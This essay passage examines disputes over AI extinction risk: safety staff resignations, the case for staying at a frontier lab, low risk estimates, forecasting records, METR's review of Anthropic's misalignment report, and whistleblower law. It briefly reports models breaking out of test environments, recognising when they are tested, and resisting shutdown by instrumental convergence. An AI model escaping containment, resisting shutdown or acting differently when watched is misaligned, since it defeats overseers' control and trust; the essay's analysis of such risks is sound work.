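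On 3 October David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had helped to draft the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). His essay focused less on the probability of disaster than on what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable.

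One argument for OpenAI's method is that real use can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, as Artemis I did with its heat shield. But trial and error works only while people can recover from the worst possible error. Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection and slow planning. "AI companies don't know how", he wrote, "but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The same week, it had cancelled a launch after the model failed its safety tests. As in the heat shield dispute, Robinson and OpenAI disagreed about who must prove what, and when.

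Some people leave AI companies for reasons other than their estimate of the risk. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-related resignations or mass statements at the leading companies since 2023. But Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in March 2026 because she thought the company had not deliberated enough before agreeing to work with the Pentagon (Michigan Public, 2026). The people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February 2026 gave varying reasons, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026).

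### Is it right to build it anyway?

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all thought AI might well kill everyone, and they did not argue about how likely that was. Coxon resigned, and the other two stayed.

The usual justification for staying is that other companies will build superintelligence anyway, so if the most careful company stops, a less careful one will get there first and everyone will be in more danger. Coxon described this as Anthropic's reasoning, and Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The argument can hold even if the risk is large. Someone who puts the danger at 15% if a careful company stops and 10% if it continues has a reason to stay, even though 10% is appalling.

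The argument for taking part depends on the careful company reducing the risk, but the company might increase it by adding another competitor. Suppose the risk is 15% without the company. If it takes part and its safety methods spread to its rivals, the risk falls to 10%. If its presence mainly speeds up the race, so that everyone cuts corners, the risk rises to 20%. With these invented figures, taking part is right only if the good outcome is more likely than the bad one. Two people can agree on all three percentages and still disagree about which outcome is more likely.

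Coxon's objections can be put in terms of this calculation. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but thought a company under pressure to race would eventually have to. He also thought there might be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. If the rivals are less reckless than Anthropic's staff believe, the 15% is too high and the case for taking part is weaker.

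The companies' conduct supports both sides. They paused some tests after the summer's break-outs, and Anthropic said it would put safety ahead of speed when they conflicted. But Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that in February Anthropic dropped a safety commitment that had applied regardless of what its rivals did.

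Another weakness is that every company can use the same argument, and if each believes it is the careful one, none of them stops. Signers of the July letter accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An agreement would remove this excuse if each company could check that the others were complying. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), three state lawmakers whose bills had already become law called on the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing their work. Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan. Someone who stays because rivals won't stop should therefore be among the strongest supporters of such an agreement.

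Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone, an objection that would stand even if the calculation came out in their favour. A nuclear regulator can accept or refuse a risk on the public's behalf, but nobody has accepted a 10% chance of extinction on behalf of everyone else, and it isn't clear who could.

Whether a person should stay also depends on what they work on. Coxon's work on pretraining made models more capable, while Hubinger's job is to make them safer. Even if they shared the same estimate of the danger and the same doubts about the race, it could be right for Coxon to leave and Hubinger to stay.

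### The case for low estimates

Some researchers who know the technology well think the danger is very small. According to Field, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing modern machine learning, puts the risk at effectively zero. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the will to dominate. They argued that evolution gave humans the drive to survive and to win, and that engineers need not build those drives into a machine.

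The standard reply is instrumental convergence. A machine told to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it may resist being switched off even without an instinct to survive. The break-outs of 2026 show that models sometimes go well beyond what anybody asked. But they happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, and a model that hacks too much when told to hack is still a long way from one that has the goal of taking over.

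Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a middle position. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but argue that its effects will be slowed by how fast people and organizations can change. They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks whose results are easy to check and its abilities on open-ended ones. They think the most neglected protection is making society more resilient.

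Breaking an estimate into steps, as with Turner's heat exchangers, shows where these views differ from Hubinger's. Suppose a worried researcher estimates a 12% chance of extinction within ten years by multiplying an 80% chance that companies build superhuman AI, a 30% chance that it pursues aims its makers can't correct, and a 50% chance that nobody then stops it in time.

| | Superhuman AI arrives | Its makers can't correct it | Nobody stops it | Overall |
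|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | 80% | 30% | 50% | 12% |
| Colleague who expects slow progress | 8% | 30% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Colleague who expects AI to be controllable | 80% | 3% | 50% | 1.2% |

The two colleagues agree on 1.2%, but for unrelated reasons. LeCun's argument about drives concerns the middle step, while much of what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue concerns the steps before and after it. The figures are illustrative, and none of these people has endorsed them.

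Low estimates also draw some support from earlier alarms about AI that came to nothing. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong about the timing, but that does not show that the danger was imaginary.

A researcher who puts the risk at 0.5% on a safety team where everyone else says 20% is also in a minority. Colleagues may think the researcher hasn't thought hard enough. Because they chose to join a safety team, their agreement partly reflects who applied, so the sceptic has some reason to discount it. But the sceptic was selected too, perhaps from a university department where nobody worried about the risk, and should adjust for that as well.

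A researcher who thinks the risk is lower than their colleagues do is useful because the team may otherwise never hear the best argument against its plans. If the team is spending most of its time on preventing an AI takeover and neglecting criminals who use AI to hack hospitals, for example, the sceptic can ask for the estimates behind that choice. Asking to drop a precaution still needs stronger evidence than asking to add one. The sceptic and the team will agree on a lot, because even a 0.5% chance that AI kills everyone means about 40 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify nearly any check that takes a few weeks.

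### What makes these disputes harder than engineering ones

Engineers who disagree about an O-ring can examine boosters from earlier flights. AI researchers have no such record of superintelligent AIs from which to count how many escaped control. Hubinger's 10% estimate is a degree of belief about a single event that has never happened, so nobody can check it by counting past cases.

Waiting to see which risk estimate is right doesn't help much, because a disaster would leave nobody to learn from it and a decade without one is weak evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per decade. After ten years without a disaster, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50% to about 47%. The outsider would need centuries of safety to reach a firm conclusion, and by then the technology would be completely different.

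The warnings are still better supported than those of the collider's critics or Browning. The researchers giving them know the field, can explain how the harm would happen, and can point to anomalous data in the break-outs and in models that recognize when someone is testing them. They resemble O'Connor and Scolese before STS-121, whose expert colleagues were also divided and who had no easy test to run. However, Discovery's crew could have taken refuge on the space station, while the public would have no similar refuge from the harm these researchers warn about.

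The evidence is also very different from the harm it is supposed to predict. If a model breaks into another company's computers, its makers' containment has failed. Concluding that a far more capable model would kill people is a much larger step, rather like judging the damage from a 20-inch piece of foam by tests on small fragments. Columbia's engineers extrapolated too optimistically, but such extrapolation can just as easily be too pessimistic.

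Most of the people at risk are outside the companies and can't examine the evidence. Axios warned its readers that the September statements were "impossible to validate or appraise", but still thought people in Congress needed to know about them.

### Scored forecasts

Researchers can score forecasts of the steps that would lead to extinction, though not forecasts of extinction itself. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions about AI and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,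 by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

These results are relevant to only one column in the table of estimates. The colleague who expected slow progress was wrong about something checkable and should now be less sure. If that colleague raises the chance of superhuman AI from 8% to 40%, the overall estimate rises from 1.2% to 6%. The colleague who thinks AI will be controllable has no reason to change their estimate, because the results give neither colleague any evidence about the middle column. For the same reason, the company leaders' good record on capabilities is not evidence that their estimates of danger are right.

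A research team could do the same for safety. Members could predict, for example, whether the next model will try to get around its monitoring in a given test, or whether a new training method will still work when the test changes. Each prediction would resolve within months, and a few dozen would show whether the worried or the relaxed members understand the systems better. These results would partly make up for the lack of a failure record. The team would have to choose questions on which the two sides expect different outcomes, or everyone would score the same.

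### Outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Another partial substitute is to let outsiders see the internal evidence. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their makers' intentions. METR's best guess, given in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that the claim was right.

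METR agreed that the risk was low but did not accept Anthropic's reasons. Its reviewers thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

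Anthropic and METR reached the same answer for different reasons, and one may hold much longer than the other. Safeguards may keep working as models improve, but a limit on capability disappears when the next model is better. METR's review would have supported an Anthropic employee who believed that the safeguards were weak and that the current risk was low. Hubinger's estimate is also consistent with the review, because he was making a prediction about a decade and METR was assessing the models of one summer.

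METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, METR can only publish its opinion. It can't order a company to stop, and the company decides what to show it.

### Reporting channels and legal protection

AI researchers have had some legal protection since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. It bars companies that develop the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who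 reported monthly updates.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists but does not have to be right. In principle, that covers an honest disagreement, even with most of the company's experts. The definition of catastrophic risk also fits the case reasonably well, since it includes a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

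The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, whereas Robinson, who oversaw safety reports, probably would have. The protection doesn't extend to announcing a concern on X or in a magazine, and a general belief that superintelligence could kill everyone is unlikely to count as a specific danger. A researcher would have a much stronger claim to protection for reporting that a particular model can escape its test environment, or that the company skipped a test its published safety framework requires.

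European law mainly protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the law. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports that a company has broken the AI Act, as long as the person had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. The Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who reports that a company never did the assessment has a clear case, but one who thinks the assessment reached the wrong conclusion may have no breach to report. The rules also protect some people who go public, mainly after official channels have failed or when there is an imminent danger to the public.

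Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The bill comes closer to covering honest disagreements than the European rules do, because the two sides would be disputing whether the company's response was appropriate.

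All three concentrate on protecting the person who reports. None requires, as the NRC does for its own staff, that an independent panel consider the objection and a manager answer it in writing. A company could set up such a panel, with reviewers from outside the team and a published summary of each case. Without one, a researcher with a minority judgment can report a danger under SB 53, hear every month that the company is looking into it, and never learn why the company disagrees.
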